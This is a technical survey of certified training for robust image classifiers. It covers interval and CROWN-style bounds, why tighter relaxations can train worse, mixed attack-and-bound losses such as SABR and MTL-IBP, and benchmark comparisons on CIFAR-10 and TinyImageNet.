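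Mao and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the size of the box that SABR propagates. As they shrank it from the full ball to 40% of the radius, tightness fell sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until tightness dropped below 0.5. Interval training therefore loses some accuracy without gaining any certified accuracy in return. The size of the propagated box affected the network's tightness more than the perturbation radius did.

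A wider network can recover a little of the loss. For example, a network might compress a large image into 100 numbers, using random directions, and then reconstruct the image from them. If the images vary in only those 100 directions, it can reconstruct each one perfectly. But intervals multiply the radius by about 64, and even the smallest possible output box is about eight times as wide as the input box. A layer as wide as the image could pass it on unchanged and avoid this loss. When Mao and colleagues widened a seven-layer network trained with intervals on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy on the training images rose steadily, whereas adding more layers lowered it. On test images, widening raised certified accuracy by at most a little over one percentage point. For the IBP network at 8/255, it lowered accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that width helped in all settings.

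### The paradox of certified training

Researchers repeatedly found that training with tighter relaxations produced worse networks than training with loose intervals, even though loose intervals greatly reduce accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues investigated why.

They compared five relaxations on four image collections. They trained a network on each relaxation's bound, then certified the test images with the same bound. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), and 8/255 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They ranked the relaxations by tightness by applying each one to the same ordinarily trained MNIST network at increasing radii and measuring the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

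Besides IBP, Fast-Lin and CROWN, the comparison includes hBox, which treats affine layers exactly and uses an interval only for the output of an unstable ReLU. It also includes CROWN-IBP without its usual final switch to intervals. The last six columns show certified accuracy in percent:

| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
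|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation does best in five of the six columns. In the sixth, the dense network on FashionMNIST, CROWN-IBP is ahead by 0.7 points.

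Training with hBox ended with a worse network than training with IBP in all six cases, even though better weights existed. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so for any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The network that IBP training found would therefore score at least as well under hBox, but gradient descent on the hBox bound failed to reach weights that good.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

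Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, which a network with one neuron can illustrate. Let the margin be 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is an adjustable constant. For any w up to 1, the true minimum is 1. The bounds are:

| w | Intervals | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
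| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero, because CROWN switches from one lower line to another there. At w = 0.1, the gradient indicates only that raising w would help slightly, not that the bound is much better on the other side of zero. An update made for other images can also push w above zero and lose almost a whole unit of certified margin. hBox has similar jumps when an unstable neuron becomes stable, but IBP and Fast-Lin have none.

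Fast-Lin has a different problem. Its bound here is (1 + w²)/2, which is lowest at w = 0, so gradient steps move w left or right depending on where it starts. The curves become far more complicated in a deep network, because each slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and every further layer combines many such ratios. Jovanović and colleagues measure this complexity by sensitivity, the highest polynomial degree that can appear in the bound when the first layer's weights move along a line. Sensitivity is 1 for IBP and hBox, but for Fast-Lin and CROWN the formula gives about 5.4 billion with five affine layers of 100 neurons. This is only an upper limit, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

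The two properties match the results. hBox has jumps but low sensitivity, Fast-Lin has high sensitivity but no jumps, and both perform worse than IBP, which has neither jumps nor high sensitivity. With only five relaxations, the match could still be a coincidence.

A further experiment on MNIST provides better evidence about jumps. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. In one version they added a constant, ω, at both ends, and in the others they added an amount between 0 and ω that jumps as the interval's limits move. The versions with jumps are all about equally tight and differ mainly in how often they jump. With ω = 2, their certified accuracy was 78.3% at the lowest jump frequency, 75.6% at ten times that frequency, 68.0% at a hundred times and 11.3% at a thousand times. The constant version, which is looser than all of these, reached 73.4%.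 So tightness helps if there are few jumps, but enough jumps outweigh the benefit. With ω = 0.01 the jumps were tiny, and every version reached about 86%.

They also tried to repair the existing relaxations. One modification of CROWN, for example, removed the jumps but made the bound much looser. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues kept the tight relaxations and changed the loss surface with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights slightly perturbed by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps if the original doesn't grow too fast.

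In the one-neuron example, CROWN's bound has slope +1 at w = 0.05, so a training step moves w away from the better region below zero, where the bound is 1. After smoothing with σ = 0.1, many of the perturbed values of w fall in that region, so the slope becomes about −2.8 and a training step moves w towards it.

The exact average is too hard to compute for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) tries random perturbations of the weights in opposite pairs and moves towards the side with the lower loss, without using gradients of the bound. RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages ordinary gradients computed at a few perturbed settings of the weights.

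They checked all finished networks with an exact verifier, so the comparison doesn't depend on how tight the training bound is. These are the certified accuracies for small networks with 5,000 to 7,000 weights:

| Images and radius | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
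| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

The paradox appears in every row of the first two result columns. CROWN with PGPE did better than IBP with ordinary training at the two small radii but not at the two large ones. When both used PGPE, CROWN did better in all four settings, partly because PGPE made the IBP networks worse. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, while ordinary training started from random weights, so smoothing is not the only difference between them.

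Balauca and colleagues used RGS for larger networks because PGPE was too slow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 281,000 weights reached 45.36% certified accuracy with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN alone, and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the gain therefore came from the tighter relaxation, and the paradox was absent even without smoothing. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large radii, so the paradox may not hold in general.

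RGS also doesn't fully match the theory. Averaging gradients misses the jumps in the loss, because a jump doesn't affect the gradient on either side of it. In the one-neuron example, RGS gives a slope of about +0.7, which still has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. Its success is therefore weak evidence that jumps caused the trouble.

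At radius 8/255, the same architecture reached 29.12% with IBP and 25.25% with CROWN and RGS. Training the IBP network further with CROWN and RGS gave 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii need stronger regularisation than CROWN provides.

Both methods need a lot of computation. One PGPE run on the small MNIST network took 304 GPU-hours. For the CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, CROWN with RGS needed about 350 GPU-hours over 160 epochs, compared with one hour for IBP on the same type of GPU. RGS only doubles the computation in each step, so most of this time goes to computing CROWN's bounds. The seven-layer network that the leading methods use, with 17 million weights, was too large for either method. In August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues reported that interval-based methods still gave the best results.

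### Which functions intervals can certify

However good the optimiser, training on interval bounds can work only if some networks that intervals can certify also compute useful functions. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such networks exist. For every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every allowed error δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval output on any box in the region is within δ of the function's true range there. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions.

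This is possible because different networks can compute the same function. Take the ramp that is 1 up to x = 0, falls steadily to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks for it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the ramp ranges from 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 1 for the first network and exactly 0 to 0.5 for the second, which has no cancelling terms.

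Baader and colleagues' proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. It clips each slice so that interval bounds overestimate it by at most its height. At most two slices can add error to the upper bound and two to the lower bound, so each bound is off by at most δ. The construction is impractical because, for an MNIST image with 784 pixels, even splitting each pixel's range in two would give a grid of 2^784 cells.

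In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) then proved a result that seems to contradict this. The result concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. A network can be robust at each point for every radius below 1, but interval arithmetic cannot prove all of this for any ReLU network.

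The proof starts from the class boundaries at −1 and 1. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must have a positive output between them and a negative output just outside, so its output is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, the interval bounds for some box strictly between them also include that output. The bounds for some box inside (−1, 1) therefore include zero, so intervals fail to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

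Both theorems hold because Baader and colleagues allow a small error, while Mirman and colleagues require proofs all the way to the boundary. A network with two ReLUs shows the difference:

0.5 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

Its output is positive exactly between −1 and 1. Intervals certify the middle point for every radius below 0.95, and the outer points for every radius below 1. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and the weight 5 with 50 raises the middle point's limit to 0.995. For every radius below 1 there is a network that intervals can certify, but no single network works for all of them, and bringing the limit closer to 1 requires steeper slopes.

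The limits are more serious for shallow networks. Mirman and colleagues prove that when the points are 2 apart and their classes alternate, intervals cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points at radius α, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At radius 0.5, the limit applies from nine points on. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points robustly, but intervals cannot prove that it does once the limit applies. Deeper networks avoid this limit, by Baader and colleagues' theorem.

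Tighter relaxations have limits of the same kind. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* shows that, for some convex, piecewise linear functions of several inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes them. For example, the maximum of two inputs can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the triangle relaxation of this expression gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that multi-neuron relaxations can also be very loose on particular networks. Both results concern exactness, and neither rules out good approximations. The triangle and multi-neuron relaxations are never looser than intervals, so they also certify the networks that Baader and colleagues construct.

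The existence theorem doesn't provide a way around NP-hardness. Suppose a polynomial-time program could convert any ReLU network into one that matches it to within 0.1 and on which interval bounds are accurate to within 0.1. We could apply it to the margin of a clause network, multiplied by 10. The true worst case of this scaled margin is about −1.67 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1.67 if it is not. The interval bounds would have the right sign in both cases, so we could decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no such program exists, so training searches for certifiable weights without a guarantee of finding them.

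## Losses between the attack and the bound, with exact checking afterwards

A certificate depends on the finished network, not on the training loss, so the loss does not have to be a bound. IBP, CROWN-IBP and the dual method raise a true lower bound on the margin, though trainers often mix in the clean loss. The most successful methods since 2022 instead train on a value between the attacked margin and the certified margin, then use a complete verifier for the proofs.

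These methods train on a loss between the attack and the bound because interval training lowers accuracy too much, training with tighter relaxations has mostly done worse, and verifiers can almost never certify networks trained on attacks alone.

### A small box around an attack point

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, kept the intervals but applied them to a small part of the perturbation ball. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), does the following for each training image:

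1. Run a gradient attack in the ball and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Take a box of radius λε, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the box on the attack point, moving it inwards if it would stick out of the ball.
4. Compute interval bounds over this small box and train on the resulting loss.

In the two-neuron network on the square of half-width 1, suppose the attack finds the worst point (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. The box is then centred at (0.9, 0). Both neurons have inputs between 0.7 and 1.1, so the rival scores at most 2.2 and the margin is at least 0.3. In general, this lower bound is 0.5 − 2λ. Intervals over the whole square gave a lower bound of −1.5.

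The value 0.3 is a correct lower bound inside the small box, but that box covers 1% of the square. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, a box of the same relative width would cover a share of 10^−3072. Müller and colleagues state that their loss is generally not a sound bound for the whole ball.

Shrinking the box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. Suppose a neuron's input interval is centred at −1. With radius 2, the interval runs from −3 to 1, and the ReLU maps it to 0 to 1, which has radius 0.5. With radius 4, it runs from −5 to 3 and maps to 0 to 3, which has radius 1.5, so doubling the input radius triples the output radius. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius if negative centres are always more common than positive ones of the same size. They observed more weight on negative inputs in trained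 networks.

For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR also multiplies the output box of every ReLU by 0.8, so the result is not a guaranteed bound even for the small box.

### Intervals for the early layers, an attack for the later ones

TAPS, a method from 2023, divides the network instead of the ball. As *CTBENCH* explains, it propagates intervals through the early layers, then runs a gradient attack on the remaining layers to search the box of intermediate values for the worst output. The intervals lower the estimated margin and an incomplete search raises it, so the two errors partly cancel.

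The two-neuron network shows how unpredictable the sum of these errors can be. Interval bounds on the first affine layer let z1 and z2 range independently from −2 to 2. A neuron that is off contributes no gradient, so the result of a gradient search over that box depends on where it starts. The search ends at a margin of −1.5 if both neurons start on, 0.5 if only one does, and 2.5 if both start off. The true worst-case margin is 0.5.

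TAPS takes a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for every class. Melis and colleagues give formulas for the computation in a training step. With ten classes, an eight-step attack and a quarter of the network's computation in the attacked layers, TAPS needs about 24 times as much as ordinary training, and SABR needs ten times as much. A variant called STAPS starts TAPS from SABR's small box.

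### Mixing the two with a weight α

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a simple weighted average works about as well as these constructions. Their method CC-IBP averages the margins against each rival class,

mixed margin = (1 − α) × attacked margin + α × certified margin,

and puts the results into the cross-entropy formula. MTL-IBP averages the losses instead:

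loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × certified loss.

The certified parts come from IBP. The constant α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. Both methods become adversarial training when α = 0 and pure interval training when α = 1.

For the two-neuron network, the attacked margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −1.5, so the mixed margin is 0.5 − 2α:

| α | Mixed margin | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss |
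|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

MTL-IBP's loss is never below CC-IBP's for the same α, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the attack loss to the certified loss as α goes from 0 to 1. SABR belongs to this class, with λ in place of α, and on this network it gives the same values as CC-IBP. They argue that being able to choose any point in this range matters more than the particular formula. Their tuning brought SABR close to the new methods on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, which supports this argument.

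Mixing helps in the example with two training images and an adjustable output weight a. The network is robust at both images if a lies between 0.625 and 1.25, but interval bounds cannot certify both for any value of a. The mixed margins are 2.5 − (2 + 2α)a for the first image and (4 − 2α)a − 2.5 for the second. With α = 0.1, both are positive if a lies between about 0.66 and 1.14.

Minimising the sum of the two CC-IBP losses at α = 0.1 gives a ≈ 0.97. The worst-case margins are then about 0.57 and 1.37, and branch and bound can prove that both are positive. Pure interval training gives a ≈ 0.53, where the second image's worst-case margin is −0.39, so training on a loose bound has produced a network that is actually vulnerable. Adversarial training would also succeed here, but only because a verifier can easily handle two unstable neurons. In a large network, some weight on the interval bound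 is needed to keep verification feasible.

### Why a positive mixed margin is not a certificate

Take the two-neuron network with a = 1 on the larger square of half-width 1.5, where it is not robust but a gradient attack can get stuck at a margin of 2.5. The interval bound is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5. With α = 0.1, the mixed margin is

0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × (−3.5) = 1.9,

which is comfortably positive for a network that an adversary can fool.

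The mixed margin would be a valid lower bound if the attack always found the worst point, because it would then average the worst-case margin with a value no larger. But confirming that the attack has found the worst point is as hard as verification.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP runs the attack over a larger ball than the one certified later. The attack loss can then exceed the worst-case loss over the certified ball, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on that loss.

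Choosing α so that the training loss matches the true worst loss as closely as possible does not always give the best network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They could not compute the true worst loss, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class and used the upper bound it reached. At 2/255, the network with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss was trained with a loss that exceeded even this upper bound on average, and training losses that were closer approximations gave worse networks.

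At 8/255, the best training loss was below the branch-and-bound loss. This is harder to interpret than the 2/255 result, because the true worst-case loss may also be below the branch-and-bound loss. The branch-and-bound figures in both comparisons came from only 100 images, but the 2/255 result is enough to show that approximation accuracy is not a reliable guide to choosing α.

The best α depends strongly on the radius. De Palma and colleagues found good values around 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, but around 0.5 for both at 8/255. Branch and bound is less effective against large perturbations, so training has to do more to make the network easy to verify.

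### Paying for the proof once

Exact margins take too long to compute in the training loop, but a complete verifier has to check each test image only once. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks they had trained with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Verification took 47 seconds per test image on average, or five and a half days for all 10,000.

Melis and colleagues describe a typical checking procedure:

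1. If the network misclassifies the clean image, count the image as uncertified.
2. Otherwise run AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. If it finds an adversarial input, the image is not robust.
3. If it finds none, try IBP, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stop as soon as one of them gives a proof.
4. If all of these fail, run branch and bound for up to 400 seconds, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for the whole procedure.

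An image still undecided when time runs out counts as uncertified, like one with a known adversarial input. Timeouts can therefore make certified accuracy too low but never too high. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

Checking now often takes longer than training. For a network that Melis and colleagues trained at 2/255, training took about seven hours and certification about 73. At 8/255, training took four hours and certification ten.

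Branch and bound helps much more at the small radius. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, it raised the share of test images certified from 51.35% with fast bounds to 63.24% at 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255. *CTBENCH* suggests that the gain at 2/255 is likely large because the mixed loss tolerates more unstable neurons, and the verifier resolves much of this instability afterwards. Interval bounds leave up to 3.42% of neurons unstable in its MTL-IBP network at that radius, compared with 1.26% in its IBP network.

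### Current results

*CTBENCH* retrained the main methods in one code base with systematic tuning. Kaulen and colleagues retuned them in 2026 with an automated search. Two other methods from 2026 add distillation, in which one network, the student, learns partly from the outputs of another, the teacher. De Palma's CC-DIST makes the student's internal features resemble those of an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a penalty that is zero if the student gives an attacked image the same class probabilities as the teacher gives the clean one.

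This penalty sets a finite target for the margin. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the student's target margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it already is. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, though their experiments do not isolate that effect.

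Each entry gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. The architecture is a seven-layer convolutional network throughout:

| Method | Results from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | *CTBENCH* | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | *CTBENCH* | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
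| STAPS | *CTBENCH* | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST | De Palma | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
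| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Giving up soundness during training clearly helps at the small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best mixed methods certify about nine percentage points more than IBP, and their clean accuracy is more than ten points higher. The gains on TinyImageNet are similar. At 8/255, every method in the table certifies between 34.9% and 35.9% of the test images, and the only benefit is a few points of clean accuracy.

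SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, at 40.39% with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its units compute distances, and its design limits how fast the outputs can change. It does much worse than the mixed methods at the smaller radii, certifying 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

With ordinary training, the same seven-layer network reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Certified training therefore still lowers clean accuracy considerably, especially at 8/255.

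### Doubts about the comparisons

Part of the apparent progress comes from weak baselines. Papers often copied earlier methods' results, which came from different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. *CTBENCH* also found errors in how several implementations handled batch normalisation. With its corrections and tuning, IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP had 8.15% more certified errors than the best newer method in published results, but only 2.48% more in *CTBENCH*.

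Kaulen and colleagues object that even a well-tuned comparison is misleading if it reports only one network per method. Developers can usually raise certified accuracy by accepting lower clean accuracy, so one method may look better only because its developers chose a different trade-off. They propose comparing the methods' Pareto fronts instead. A network is on its method's Pareto front if no other network from that method improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

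The search for these fronts used 300 training trials for each method and setting, with fast bounds to guide it and α,β-CROWN to check the selected networks. It found much better settings even for CROWN-IBP, an old method, which reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in *CTBENCH*. Part of the gain came from restoring the gradual shift from clean to certified loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary.

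Across the fronts, SABR tended to do best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. At 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared, including plain IBP, contributed networks to the combined front. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

The 2026 results for distillation show how much tuning can matter. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks in all five of their settings, including two on MNIST. But on TinyImageNet, the older MTL-IBP, as tuned by Kaulen and colleagues, certifies 30.67% of the images, about two and a half points more than AD-CERT. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their setup, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.80%, nearly five points below De Palma's figure, though they acknowledge that more tuning might close some of that gap.

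Many of the remaining differences are too small to rank methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that results varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, and they disregard differences from earlier work that are smaller than this. By this standard, AD-CERT's lead of 0.43 points over *CTBENCH*'s MTL-IBP at 8/255 is not significant. Melis and colleagues measured averages of 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.90. This is some evidence that AD-CERT is better, but each average comes from only three runs.

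A more serious problem is that researchers commonly tune on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments so that others could compare the results, but call it "clearly problematic". They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The networks chosen this way did worse on the test set at almost every point of the fronts. Setting images aside can leave fewer for training, which might explain part of the drop. Still, the accuracies in the table are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images.

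Kaulen and colleagues also question the long time limits. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the fronts essentially unchanged and cut the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify, rather than running verification for ever longer to certify a few more images.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

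Adversarially trained networks still resist attacks better than certified ones. The table compares *CTBENCH*'s MTL-IBP networks with networks trained by EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training. All figures are percentages of the test images:

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC, accuracy under attack | 72.42 | 42.48 | 33.16 |
| MTL-IBP, accuracy under attack | 67.69 | 36.02 | 28.49 |
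| MTL-IBP, certified accuracy | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, unresolved | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The unresolved images are those for which the attacks found no adversarial input and the verifier found no proof within 1,000 seconds. At 2/255, they make up about two fifths of the eight-point gap between EDAC's accuracy under attack and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. At 8/255, they make up less than a tenth of a seven-point gap, and a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points to MTL-IBP's certified accuracy.

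AD-CERT's accuracy under attack exceeds its certified accuracy by 3.31 points at 2/255, 0.85 at 8/255 and 2.95 on TinyImageNet. The share of inputs left unresolved is at most this large, because branch and bound may find adversarial inputs that AutoAttack missed.

The rest of the gap, between the two networks' accuracies under attack, is harder to interpret, because stronger attacks might lower EDAC's figure. *CTBENCH* lists the certified accuracy of adversarially trained networks as approximately zero because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images it tried. If a network's certified accuracy were 25%, the verifier would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. But the same happened with two kinds of adversarial training in all five settings, so the true figures are probably low. They reflect only what the verifier can prove in 1,000 seconds, and these networks may still be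 robust on most of the images where attacks fail.
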